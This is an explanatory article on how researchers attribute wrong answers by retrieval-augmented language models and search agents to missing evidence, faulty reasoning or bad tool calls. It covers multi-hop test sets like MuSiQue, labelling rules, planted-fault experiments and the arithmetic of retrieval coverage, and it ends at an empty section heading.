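# Missing evidence, faulty reasoning and wrong tool calls as causes of error in retrieval-augmented language models

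## How retrieval-augmented models answer questions and where they go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question as well as what it learned in training. Training data ends at some date and covers obscure subjects thinly, so a model relying on training alone may invent a plausible answer when it lacks a fact. Fetched documents can supply the fact, but the search may miss the right documents, or the model may misuse them. Researchers disagree about which failure causes most wrong answers, partly because they distinguish the two in different ways.

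A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs several linked facts, usually from different documents. An example is "Who married the publisher of The North Star?" The North Star was an American abolitionist newspaper founded in 1847. The expected answer, Helen Pitts Douglass, rests on two facts: Frederick Douglass published the paper, and she was his wife. The question is awkward for a search system because it never mentions Douglass.

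### Corpus, retriever and agent

The corpus is the collection of documents that the system can search, such as the whole of English Wikipedia or a company's manuals. Engineers usually cut long documents into passages, or chunks. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of about 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The retriever is the program that takes a query and returns the passages it ranks highest, often the top five.

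Some retrievers rank text by the words it contains. The keyword tool that Du and colleagues built multiplies the number of times each keyword occurs in a chunk of text by the keyword's length in characters, then adds up the results. It gives longer keywords more weight because they tend to be more specific. With the keywords "The North Star", "publisher" and "married", a chunk that contains the newspaper's name twice and "married" once scores 2 × 14 + 7 = 35. A chunk that contains the name once and "publisher" once scores only 14 + 9 = 23, even if it identifies the publisher. Other retrievers rank by meaning, turning the query and the stored sentences into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. They score each sentence by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. Both methods measure resemblance to the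 query, which is only a rough guide to whether a passage helps answer the question.

The simplest RAG system retrieves once. It sends the user's question $q$ to the retriever $R$, gets back a set of passages $D = R(q; C)$ from the corpus $C$, and has the model generate an answer $y = G(q, D)$. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that this pipeline gives the model no way to request missing information. For the North Star question, a single query about a newspaper must also retrieve a passage about Douglass's marriage. This may happen if one biography covers both. If the two facts are in separate documents, the second document may share almost no words with the query.

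A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, what to read and when to answer. It works in a loop. In each round, the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program such as a search engine or a document reader. The program's output, called the observation, is added to the model's input for the next round. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, the agent has a working memory $M_t$ that begins as the question and grows with each observation, until the model decides to stop and generates $y = G(M_T)$. Unlike single-shot retrieval, the agent can write a second query after reading the results of the first, so the second query can include the name "Douglass".

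Du and colleagues' agent has three tools: a keyword search and a semantic search, which return chunk numbers with short snippets, and a chunk reader, which returns a chunk's full text. The model makes one call per round. If it reaches the round limit without an answer, the system prompts it to answer from what it has gathered. The trace is the saved record of the queries, returned passages, pages read, reasoning and answer, and it is the main material for working out why an answer was wrong.

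### One right run and three wrong ones

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on the North Star question, both with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini and the same retriever. In the successful run, the agent also kept a written checklist of open sub-questions. It first searched with the question itself and found evidence that Douglass was the publisher, and the checklist then included finding his wife. The next search returned a chunk of Douglass's biography containing the words "Helen Pitts Douglass, his second wife", and the agent gave her name.

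The other run had no checklist. The agent searched for "The North Star, publisher, married", and a top result mentioned William Cooper Nell, a contributor to the newspaper. The agent read Nell's biography, which did not answer the question, then searched for "William Cooper Nell, married, wife" and read another irrelevant passage about a marriage. In the fifth round it answered "Sarah Jane Emery". The passage on Douglass's marriage was in the corpus, but none of the agent's queries retrieved it. This is a missing-evidence failure, meaning a wrong answer given when the search had not retrieved the needed evidence. The answer was also premature, because the agent gave it before finding sufficient evidence, even though Wei and colleagues allowed up to fifteen rounds.

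If the first search had returned both needed passages alongside Nell's biography, and the model had still settled on Nell as the publisher and given the same wrong answer, that would be a reasoning failure, which is a wrong answer given even though the search retrieved the needed evidence. The model makes the same mistaken step in both runs. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through research papers, defines the term more narrowly. The agent must also have read the evidence correctly and failed only in comparing or combining it.

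In a tool-call failure, the agent might work out that Douglass was the publisher and find a promising snippet from chunk 127, but then call the chunk reader with "Frederick Douglass" where the tool expects a number. It gets an error, repeats the call, gets the same error, and guesses. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) catalogues such errors in agents that reconcile invoices. Sometimes the model skips the call and writes a fluent answer instead, and sometimes it makes the call with a wrong tool name, broken syntax or an invented parameter. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of questions that require several tools, also lists calling an irrelevant tool and misunderstanding what a tool returned. The latter is a reasoning failure if the output contained the needed evidence. Because the agent in the example never opened chunk 127, it lacks the passage on Douglass's marriage,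 and a researcher who checked only which passages it read would classify the failure as missing evidence.

The answer key in this example is also shaky. The Library of Congress, in *Frederick Douglass Newspapers, 1847 to 1874*, describes Douglass as the paper's founder and editor and names Nell as its first publisher. A catalogue record, ECU Libraries' *The North star*, lists Nell as publisher until June 1848, then John Dick until December 1849, and Douglass only after that. So the agent that chose Nell had a defensible reading of the question, but its answer was still wrong because Nell's wife was Frances Ann Ames. Douglass married twice, and a strict grader with "Helen Pitts Douglass" on the key would mark his first wife, Anna Murray, as an error. Problems like these affect counts of wrong answers before anyone analyses the causes.

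### Where missing evidence comes from

A needed passage can be missing from a trace for three reasons. The corpus may not contain it, the retriever may rank it too low to return for any query the agent might reasonably write, or the agent may never have issued a query that would have returned it. Wei and colleagues, who take the corpus as given, call a passage "unreachable" if no query the agent could have issued would return it, and "unasked" if some such query would have returned it but the agent did not issue it. The Douglass passage was unasked, since the same retriever returned it in the successful run. A reader could not have told this from the failed trace alone, because an unreachable passage would also be missing from it.

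*AtlasNav* (2026) tracks retrieval in stages, checking whether a document is in the corpus, whether it appears in the agent's results, whether the agent opens it, and whether the agent finds the decisive passage. Evidence can be lost at any of these stages. Researchers have to choose whether a document that appeared in the results but was never opened counts as "retrieved".

Errors are hard to assign to a single class when a passage is missing because the agent never searched for it. An agent that reads about a contributor to a newspaper and then searches for the contributor's wife has made a bad inference about what to search for next. The visible result is a missing passage, but the cause is a reasoning failure. Wei and colleagues call the general pattern search drift. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes a similar pattern, "premature branch commitment", in which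 an agent keeps issuing queries about a candidate it has failed to verify. One run can easily have both missing evidence, which is what the trace lacks at the end, and a reasoning failure, which is a mistake along the way.

### Why the cause matters

The claim that missing evidence is the main cause of wrong answers in retrieval-augmented models, ahead of faulty reasoning and faulty tool calls, matters in practice because the fixes have little in common. If the corpus lacks the facts, someone has to add documents. If the retriever can't find them, a better embedding model or a longer result list may help. Neither change would have done much for the agent that was searching for Nell's wife. For cases where the agent never looks for the evidence it needs, Wei and colleagues argue for a mechanism that keeps unresolved sub-questions in view during the search. Reasoning failures on retrieved evidence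 call for a stronger model, or for a checker that tests whether the passages support the answer before the agent gives it. Tool-call failures are probably the most mechanical to fix. For small models, Huang and colleagues recommend extra validation and automatic retries.

So the claim could be true of the traces and still mislead a team deciding what to build. If most of the missing passages were ones the model never searched for, a team relying only on the count of missing evidence would buy a better retriever when the problem was how the model directed the search.

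### The test sets

Checking the claim requires a list of the passages each question needs. Annotators or the builders of a test set mark these "gold passages" as either necessary or sufficient for the right answer. Four test sets with such labels recur often in this research.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Most of the questions rely on a bridge entity that links the two paragraphs, as Douglass links the newspaper to the wife. The rest ask for a comparison, such as which of two basketball players appeared for more teams. The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. In the easier setting, the model receives the two source paragraphs mixed with eight similar-looking ones. In the harder setting, it has to find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

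*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates. The questions draw on Wikipedia and on Wikidata, a database of facts in the form subject, property, object. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter and includes the two facts needed to answer it: the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl, and the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. Researchers can use these facts to check the intermediate step as well as the final answer. Most questions have two gold paragraphs, but those that compare two things through a bridge, such as which of two films has the older director, have four.

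The North Star question comes from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built because many earlier multi-hop questions allow shortcuts. *MuSiQue* cites a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. *MuSiQue* joins pairs of single-fact questions in which the answer to the first appears in the second. It then uses trained models to discard pairs whose second question those models can answer with the linking name hidden. The dataset contains 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with its sub-questions, intermediate answers and supporting paragraphs. Shortcuts also make errors harder to sort by cause, because if a model can answer without a gold passage,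 the passage's absence from a failed run does not prove that the missing passage caused the failure.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions written so that the answers are difficult to find on the open web, and replaces the web with a fixed corpus so that different agents search the same documents. OpenAI's o3 model was given each question and its answer, and proposed web pages to support every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking and supplementing the pages, after which 830 questions remained. The corpus contains 100,195 documents, including distracting ones.

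BrowseComp-Plus labels documents at two levels. "Evidence" documents support the clues in a question, and each question has 6.1 of them on average. "Gold" documents, 2.9 per question on average, contain the final answer, literally or by implication. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) treats the gold documents as sufficient to derive the answer, which is a stronger property than containing it. MuSiQue uses "gold" differently. It labels both North Star passages as gold, the one on the publisher and the one on the marriage. BrowseComp-Plus would label both as evidence and only the marriage passage as gold, although a page that names Douglass's wife does not by itself show that he published the North Star.

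An agent can retrieve a gold document without seeing the answer. The standard search tool in BrowseComp-Plus returns the top five documents but shows only the first 512 tokens of each. Chen and colleagues calculated that for 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document has the answer within those tokens. For the other 13.5%, an agent with no other tool would not see the answer even if it retrieved every gold document.

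## Rules for deciding why an answer was wrong

Identifying the cause of a failed run from its trace and gold labels requires a labelling rule, and two sensible rules can give opposite results for the same run.

*When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) uses the example of a MuSiQue question about who was president of the new country that joined Satyo Husodo's birth country in establishing a Commission on Truth and Friendship. The expected answer, Francisco Guterres, depends on three facts: Husodo was born in Indonesia, Indonesia's partner in the commission was East Timor, and Guterres was East Timor's president. An agent might find the passages for the first two facts, then mistakenly search for the president of Indonesia and answer "Joko Widodo".

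The trace now holds two of the three gold passages. If the rule requires all three, this is a missing-evidence failure, because the agent never retrieved the passage on Guterres. If the rule requires only one, it is a reasoning failure, because the agent had gold evidence and still answered wrongly. Under an earliest-error rule, the researcher attributes the failure to the first step that went wrong, which is the query about Indonesia. All three descriptions of the run are accurate, so checking the facts more carefully would not settle which label is right.

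The any-passage rule makes sense when one document is enough to derive the answer. On MuSiQue, where each passage supplies one step of the reasoning, it would overlook most cases where the search didn't find a needed passage.

### Matching traces to gold passages

String matching is the method that takes the least effort. MuSiQue's supporting paragraphs don't line up with a RAG system's chunks, so Wei and colleagues use a 40-character fingerprint of each paragraph to find the chunk that contains it. They then check whether the search ever returned that chunk. A script can apply this test the same way to every failure, which a human reader can't guarantee.

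The fingerprints find a chunk for 87.9% of the gold paragraphs. How the script treats the other 12.1% could matter a lot. If it counts an unmatched paragraph as never retrieved, some runs with complete evidence will be labeled as missing evidence. If it ignores the paragraph, some runs with incomplete evidence will be labeled as reasoning errors. If the unmatched paragraphs are spread evenly, every gold paragraph is matched for about 77% of questions with two gold paragraphs and about 60% of questions with four, so the labels are probably least reliable for the longest chains.

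Wei and colleagues combine the matching with a fixed priority order, going down a list of causes and stopping at the first that fits:

1. Judge error: the answer contains the expected text, but the language model that grades answers marked it wrong.
2. Gave up: the answer contains a phrase such as "not found".
3. Reasoning error: the search returned every supporting passage and the answer is still wrong.
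4. Missing evidence: the search never returned at least one supporting passage.

Checking the rules in order gives each failure exactly one label, but the order also affects each label's share of the failures. If an agent never finds a passage it needs and says so, the run is labelled "gave up", although missing evidence may be the only thing wrong with it. Wei and colleagues labelled 551 wrong answers from the A-RAG agent with the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and put 382 of them (69.3%) under missing evidence and 36 under "gave up". If all 36 lacked a needed passage, checking for missing evidence before abstentions would raise the missing-evidence share to 75.9%. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the same change could raise it from 66.4% to 78.3%.

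The judge-error class also relies on the assumption that an answer containing the expected text is correct. A grader may have been right to reject such an answer if it names two people and only one of them is correct.

How a premature answer is classified can also depend on what the agent writes down. If Wei and colleagues' checklist agent ticks off a sub-question without having the gold evidence for it and then answers wrongly, the failure counts as a reasoning error. Plain A-RAG has no checklist, so its premature wrong answers generally count as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may undercount premature answers by plain A-RAG.

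### Assigning the error to a stage of the system

Engineers often want to know which component to repair. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into sixteen types under four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. The paper's main test system retrieves only once, finding eight chunks. A reranker (a second model that reorders chunks by relevance) passes on the best five, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes the answer.

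In one example from Leung and colleagues, the question is whether H. Price or G. Torres received the longer prison sentence. The retriever found the chunk that gives Price's sentence as eight years, but the reranker ranked it too low to be passed on, so this evidence was missing from the model's context. The model answered that Torres's four-year sentence was longer, adding that the context did not mention Price's sentence. Leung and colleagues class this as a reranking error.

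The researchers labelled the same errors by hand and with an automatic method, RAGEC. For the manual labels, they reviewed 406 answers that GPT-4o had marked wrong, confirmed 377 as errors, and assigned each to the earliest stage at which something had gone wrong. They did this themselves because it takes expertise in RAG systems. RAGEC instead works backward from the answer. If more than half of the gold chunks reached the answering model, RAGEC assigns the error to generation. If not, and the reranker dropped a gold chunk that the retriever had found, it assigns the error to reranking. For the remaining errors, GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and checks whether they appear in the gold chunks. If fewer than 80% do, RAGEC assigns the error to chunking, and otherwise to retrieval.

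Under this rule, the wrong answer "Joko Widodo" would be a generation error, since two of three gold passages is more than half. Leung and colleagues chose the threshold because several chunks may contain the same fact, so a subset can be enough. That is reasonable for their test set, DragonBall, which covers finance, law and medicine, but it works poorly for a chain of distinct facts. They also used GPT-4o-mini to identify the gold chunks, running it ten times and keeping the chunks it picked more than eight times.

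People and RAGEC, the automatic rule, agreed on the stage for 57.8% of the 377 errors. The largest group of disagreements is 40 errors that people attributed to retrieval and RAGEC attributed to generation. Some of the other disagreements are about which early stage was at fault, which matters less here. When chunking, retrieval and reranking are merged into one class, the two sets of labels agree on 286 errors, or 76%, while random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 59%. The merged class only roughly matches missing evidence, because it also includes errors caused by chunks so long or irrelevant that they confuse the model.

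This comparison isolates the effect of the rule, because the system, questions and wrong answers are identical. The share of errors that arose before generation is 75% by the human labels and 68% by the automatic ones. For about a quarter of the errors, the two sets of labels disagree on whether the error arose before generation, but these disagreements go in both directions and partly cancel out in the totals.

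Simpler automatic methods did worse. When Leung and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all the material and asked it to choose among the sixteen types at once, it matched the human choice of stage in 41.1% of cases. When it checked the stages in order and stopped at the first apparent error, it matched in 47.5% of cases but identified no chunking errors correctly. The model could hardly judge whether a cut in a document had done harm without seeing how the later stages used the chunks.

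### A language model as the labeller

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work through a fixed order of checks. The model receives the question, the whole trace and the correct answer, but not the gold passages.

The first check is whether the answer is right but in the wrong form, such as "27 years old" where the answer key has "27". This class exists because any answer that fails an exact text match counts as a failure. A more lenient grader would pass many of these answers, which would reduce the total number of failures and raise every other class's share.

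If the answer is wrong in substance, the model checks whether the retrieved evidence was enough to derive the correct answer. If it was, the error is one of reasoning. In one such case, the agent was asked whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan is further south in China. It retrieved text placing Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, but answered Kaiyuan.

When the evidence was insufficient, the model checks the queries. A valid query is specific, seeks relevant information, and uses only names and facts from the question or earlier evidence. If at least one valid query failed to retrieve the needed evidence, the model labels the failure a retriever error. If flawed reasoning made all the unsuccessful queries invalid, through an invented name or an unsupported assumption, the model labels it a search error. The mistake of the agent that looked up the president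 of Indonesia would probably count as a search error, because its query was well formed but about the wrong country.

The North Star run is harder to classify under these definitions. Its opening query used only words from the question and missed the passage on Douglass's marriage, so the run could count as a retriever error. But the same retriever returned that passage in the successful run, so a "retriever error" in this scheme can occur even when the retriever is able to find the passage. The scheme also has no class for a faulty answer key, because the prompt instructs the model to accept the key as correct.

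The team used a large model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to label the failures of three search agents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Of 3,131 failures, it attributed 1,633 (52%) to retriever error, 702 (22%) to search error, 420 (13%) to reasoning error and 376 (12%) to format error. By these labels, evidence was insufficient in about three quarters of the failures. The agents ran on small open models, so the proportions may not hold for stronger ones.

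Jiao and colleagues then trained a small model to reproduce the labels, and it matched them 81.3% of the time. That figure measures how well the small model imitates the large one, and both could make the same mistakes. The team reports inspecting the AI-assisted annotations but gives no rate of agreement between people and Qwen3.5-Plus. In 364 of its 587 mismatches, the small model confused retriever error with search error. Merging those two classes would raise the match to about 93%, so it seems much easier to label consistently whether evidence was sufficient than why it was insufficient.

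Repairing failures partly tests whether their labels are right. Reasoning afresh over the same evidence should help fix a reasoning error, and rewording the queries should help fix a retriever error. Repeating the repair on the 587 mislabelled failures with Qwen3.5-Plus's better labels, and everything else unchanged, raised the share repaired from 17.2% to 19.8%. The gain was small partly because the repairs for retriever and search errors overlap. For failures that Qwen3.5-Plus labelled as reasoning errors, the share rose from 33.3% to 39.0%.

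### Two labellings of A-RAG

Studies disagree most sharply about what causes A-RAG's errors. Du and colleagues, who built A-RAG, read the first 100 wrong answers it gave on MuSiQue with GPT-5-mini and classified 82 of them as "reasoning chain error". Wei and colleagues ran it on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with GPT-4o-mini and classified at least two thirds of the failures as missing evidence.

| Label on MuSiQue failures | Du and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with MiniLM | Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3 embeddings |
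|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers labelled | 100 | 551 | 577 |
| Reasoning | 82% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Missing evidence | 6% (answer not in corpus) | 69.3% | 66.4% |
| Gave up | 3% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| Judge error | 9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

Du and colleagues concluded that the main problem had shifted to "found documents but reasoned incorrectly", but their breakdown of the 82 cases doesn't fully support that wording. They describe 40% (about 33 cases) as entity confusion, in which the model read chunks containing the gold information but other material distracted it. Another 28% (about 23) are "wrong strategy", meaning badly constructed search queries, and 22% (about 18) are misunderstandings of the question. In the last 10% (about 8), the agent used up its search rounds without finding the answer.

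Only the 33 cases of entity confusion are defined as ones in which the model had read the gold information. The 31 cases of bad queries or exhausted rounds look much more like failed searches. The "exhausted rounds" and "gave up" categories also differ only slightly. In both, the agent ran out of rounds, and in the "gave up" cases it then reported finding nothing.

A rough re-sorting shows how much the rule could matter. If all 31 failed searches lacked a gold passage, adding the 6 cases where the corpus had no answer gives 37 missing-evidence failures out of 100. The entity confusions and misunderstandings may also lack passages, because a model can read one gold chunk, make a mistake and never reach the next. If they all did, the total would be 88. Wei and colleagues' 66–69% lies inside that range, so the difference in rules could in principle account for the whole gap.

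But the models also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the rule alone. In Du and colleagues' tests, A-RAG answered 74.1% of MuSiQue questions correctly with GPT-5-mini and 46.1% with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini fails on fewer questions, presumably harder ones, and may well find more of the evidence before it fails. Two smaller differences are that Du and colleagues read only the first 100 failures, while Wei and colleagues labelled them all, and that the two teams' keyword tools rank chunks by different formulas. Neither team matched gold passages in GPT-5-mini's traces or had people read 100 of GPT-4o-mini's, either of which would separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

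The mix of errors can change with the test set, even when the model and the readers stay the same. Du and colleagues also labelled 100 failures of A-RAG with GPT-5-mini on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where reasoning chain errors made up 45%, a smaller share than on MuSiQue. The model gave up in 33% of cases, compared with 3% on MuSiQue. The graders wrongly rejected the answer in 19% of cases, and the corpus lacked the answer in 3%. Entity confusion accounted for 71% of the reasoning errors and bad queries for the other 29%, and none came from misunderstanding the question.

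### Testing the labels with planted faults

In an ordinary failed run, nobody knows for certain which step caused the wrong answer. Pothuru and colleagues avoid this by causing the failure themselves. Their test, AgenticRAG-FP, takes a run and damages the evidence or query at a chosen hop (one round of search). The agent then carries on, writing new queries in response to the damage. If the final answer is wrong, the researchers check whether a diagnostic method can identify the hop they damaged.

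The team planted "structural" faults in runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 on three-hop MuSiQue questions. Some of these faults are easy to notice, such as empty results or off-topic documents, and others add a false or outdated claim. In separate runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, the team altered a single fact in an otherwise relevant document. The table gives the share of failed runs in which each method identified the right hop, with the number of failed runs in brackets.

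| Method | Structural, hop 1 (43) | Structural, hop 2 (36) | Structural, hop 3 (21) | Altered fact, hop 1 (91) | Altered fact, hop 2 (51) | Altered fact, hop 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model judge | 26% | 25% | 43% | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair one hop, keep later hops | 51% | 25% | 48% | 88% | 59% | not tested |
| Repair one hop, rerun later hops | not run | not run | not run | 92% | 14% | not tested |

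The coverage rule measures how much of the final answer's wording appears in the evidence at each hop, and picks the earliest hop below a threshold. Early hops in a chain rarely contain the final answer. For example, the passage establishing that Husodo came from Indonesia need not mention Guterres. The rule therefore chose hop 1 in 96 of the 100 structural failures, and its 91% there is no better than always answering "hop 1". Pothuru and colleagues call this baseline Doctor-RAG, but it is their own adaptation. In Jiao and colleagues' method, a model judges whether the evidence as a whole was sufficient, so the zeros in the table do not test that method. A coverage rule might also do better if it compared each hop's evidence with the fact that hop was meant to supply.

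The language model judge reads the trace and predicts which hop went wrong first. It was right in 29 of 100 cases across the three structural groups, slightly less often than random guessing among three hops, which would be right about a third of the time. It did better on altered facts, where it was right in 84 of 177 cases.

The repair methods change the trace to test whether a particular hop caused the error. One replaces the evidence at a candidate hop with a clean retrieval, keeps all later hops as they were, and asks for a new answer. If the new answer is correct, the method attributes the error to that hop. This can go wrong because the agent wrote its later queries in response to the fault, so the fault may still affect the later evidence after the repair. The other method has the agent redo everything after the repaired hop. In principle that removes the fault's effects on later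 hops, but a fresh run can also reach the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the planted fault.

When facts were altered at hop 2, the repair method that kept the later hops identified the faulty hop in 30 of 51 cases and the judge did so in 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The repair method that reran the later hops identified it in only 7. Both repair methods tried the earliest hop first and stopped at the first success, which may favour early hops. They were also limited to two repairs, so they never tried hop 3 in the altered-fact runs.

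One of these runs used the Guterres question. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the evidence at hop 2 and let the agent continue, and it replied that the evidence did not provide the president's name. The coverage rule and the repair that reran later hops both attributed the error to hop 1, and the judge attributed it to hop 3. Only the repair that kept the later hops attributed it to hop 2, where the evidence had been changed. A simple rule-based method attributed it to the writing of the answer instead of any search.

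It is hard to decide why an answer was wrong partly because a planted error often leaves little trace. Of the 177 failed runs with an altered fact, only 60 had a final answer containing any of the false wording. Of the 301 altered-fact runs with a later query, including runs that recovered, 19 had the false wording in a later query. Usually the agent went wrong in some other way, so reading backward from the wrong answer would not lead to the planted error.

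These results come from small groups. For the judge at structural hop 3, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 71%. The agent recovered from more than 80% of the structural faults, which left only 10 failures at hop 3. The failures at the three hops came from different sets of questions, so the columns do not show how accuracy changes with depth for the same question. The experiment also had no control in which the agent resumed without a planted fault, so some runs may have failed for unrelated reasons. The judge, the coverage rule and both repair methods all received the correct answer, which a deployed system would not have.

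Even so, the results are a reason for caution about earliest-error labels, including those made by people, because a person reading a trace faces the same problem as the judge. The results matter less for counts based on gold passages, because a script can establish that a search never returned a passage without identifying the step that caused it to be missed.

### Shortcuts in the test labels

Planted faults have their own weakness, because planting them may leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines three test sets for methods that find the faulty step or agent in a failed run. The runs come from general AI agents doing tasks such as coding and text games, so the findings apply to RAG only by analogy.

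The test set Who&When Pro includes 311 runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent. Each error was planted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resuming the run. In 310 of the runs, no later step has any written reasoning. A rule that always chose the final step containing reasoning would therefore be right for 99.7% of the runs, even though it ignores the content of every step. A simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step in isolation found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of them when it read the whole run.

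Xu and Gao also trained small language models on these labels. The trained judges scored 99.7% or higher, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points from the same change. So the training had mostly taught the models to detect where the reasoning stopped, and their near-perfect scores were weak evidence of whether they could find a mistake.

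The choice of score can also mislead. On Aegis, where the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation, always naming all the agents scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only fully correct answers counted, this approach scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Pothuru and colleagues plant faults in the evidence or the query and let the agent write its own reasoning afterward, so ALFAgent's clue should not appear in their runs. But an empty or off-topic result is still easy to notice, and they added the altered facts partly to include less obvious faults.

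The most relevant result for judging such tests comes from AFTraj, which mixes 108 planted errors with 55 that agents made on their own. Xu and Gao found that a word-based classifier reading one turn at a time located 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% and 54.5%. Each was right on 82 of the 163 errors overall, but they would not have tied if the proportion of planted errors had been different. Task type may explain part of the classifier's uneven accuracy, because every coding failure in the set was planted and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks. Among the 68 failures in those other tasks, the gap between the classifier's accuracy on planted and natural errors was 12.5 points, compared with 45.7 in the whole set, and the sample was too small to rule out no difference. A method's accuracy on planted errors may therefore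 be a poor guide to its accuracy on searches that failed naturally.

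## The arithmetic of coverage and the limits of retrievers

Even if every label were right, a count of errors by cause would depend on how often the search succeeds as well as on how well the model reasons. Let $c$ be the share of questions for which the search retrieves all the needed evidence. Let $a_1$ be the model's accuracy on those questions, and $a_0$ its accuracy on the rest, where it may still answer from memory, by a shortcut or by luck. Every question falls into one group or the other, so overall accuracy is

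$$A = c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0$$

Errors split the same way. Wrong answers with evidence missing make up $(1-c)(1-a_0)$ of all questions, and wrong answers with complete evidence make up $c(1-a_1)$. Together they equal $1-A$, so the share of errors due to missing evidence is

$$\frac{(1-c)(1-a_0)}{1-A}$$

This follows the strict labelling rule, which requires every gold passage. Tool-call failures have no separate term. A bad call lowers $c$ if it keeps a gold passage out of the trace, or $a_1$ if it happens after the evidence is complete.

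Suppose an invented agent with $c = 0.7$, $a_1 = 0.8$ and $a_0 = 0.05$ answers 1,000 questions. It finds all the evidence for 700 and gets 140 of those wrong. It gets 285 of the other 300 wrong, so missing evidence accounts for 285 of 425 errors, or 67%. If a better retriever raises $c$ to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the agent gets 180 questions wrong with complete evidence and 95 without it. Missing evidence then accounts for only 35% of errors. Reasoning errors are now the majority, although the model reasons no better or worse than before. Their number rises from 140 to 180 because the agent has complete evidence more often.

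The share of errors caused by reasoning therefore does not measure reasoning ability. Suppose a second agent has $c = 0.5$ and $a_1 = 0.6$, with $a_0$ still 0.05. Reasoning accounts for 30% of its errors, compared with 65% for the agent with the improved retriever, yet the second agent fails twice as often when the evidence is complete.

### What a repair would gain

Perfect coverage would raise accuracy from $A$ to $a_1$, a gain of $(1-c)(a_1-a_0)$. Perfect use of the evidence already found would raise accuracy by $c(1-a_1)$. The table gives both gains for the first agent at three levels of coverage.

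| | $c = 0.7$ | $c = 0.8$ | $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Share of errors due to missing evidence | 67% | 54% | 35% |
| Gain from perfect coverage | 22.5 points | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Gain from perfect use | 14 points | 16 points | 18 points |

At a coverage of $c = 0.7$, missing evidence causes errors on 28.5% of questions, but perfect coverage would raise accuracy by only 22.5 points. The model would still get a fifth of the newly covered questions wrong, so gaining the other 6 points also requires perfect use of the evidence. At $c = 0.8$, missing evidence still causes most errors, but perfect use of the evidence would raise accuracy slightly more than perfect coverage would.

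These gains assume that $a_1$ stays fixed, which is doubtful. Questions whose evidence is hard to find are probably harder in other ways too, so the model might get fewer than 80% of them right even with the evidence. A search that returns fifty passages instead of five will find more gold passages, but it will also return more distracting text, which could lower accuracy on questions whose evidence the smaller search already found. Experiments that give the model only the gold passages avoid this distraction, so they may overstate what a better search would achieve.

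Irrelevant passages can mislead the model, so $a_0$ can differ from its accuracy without any search. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports that adding retrieved passages lowered a factuality measure for GPT-4o's responses from 68.0% to 62.0%. On 308 medical questions, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.1% to 70.5%, or about two questions, for GPT-4o. These figures pool questions with and without good evidence, so they don't show in which group performance fell.

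*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses a simpler version of the formula to decide whether to search. It multiplies the chance of a correct retrieval by the chance of a correct answer given that retrieval, and recommends searching only if the product exceeds the model's chance of answering correctly from memory. This sets $a_0$ to zero. With $c = 0.7$ and $a_1 = 0.8$, the product is 0.56, so the model should skip the search if it has a better than 56% chance of answering correctly from memory.

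### Coverage over several facts

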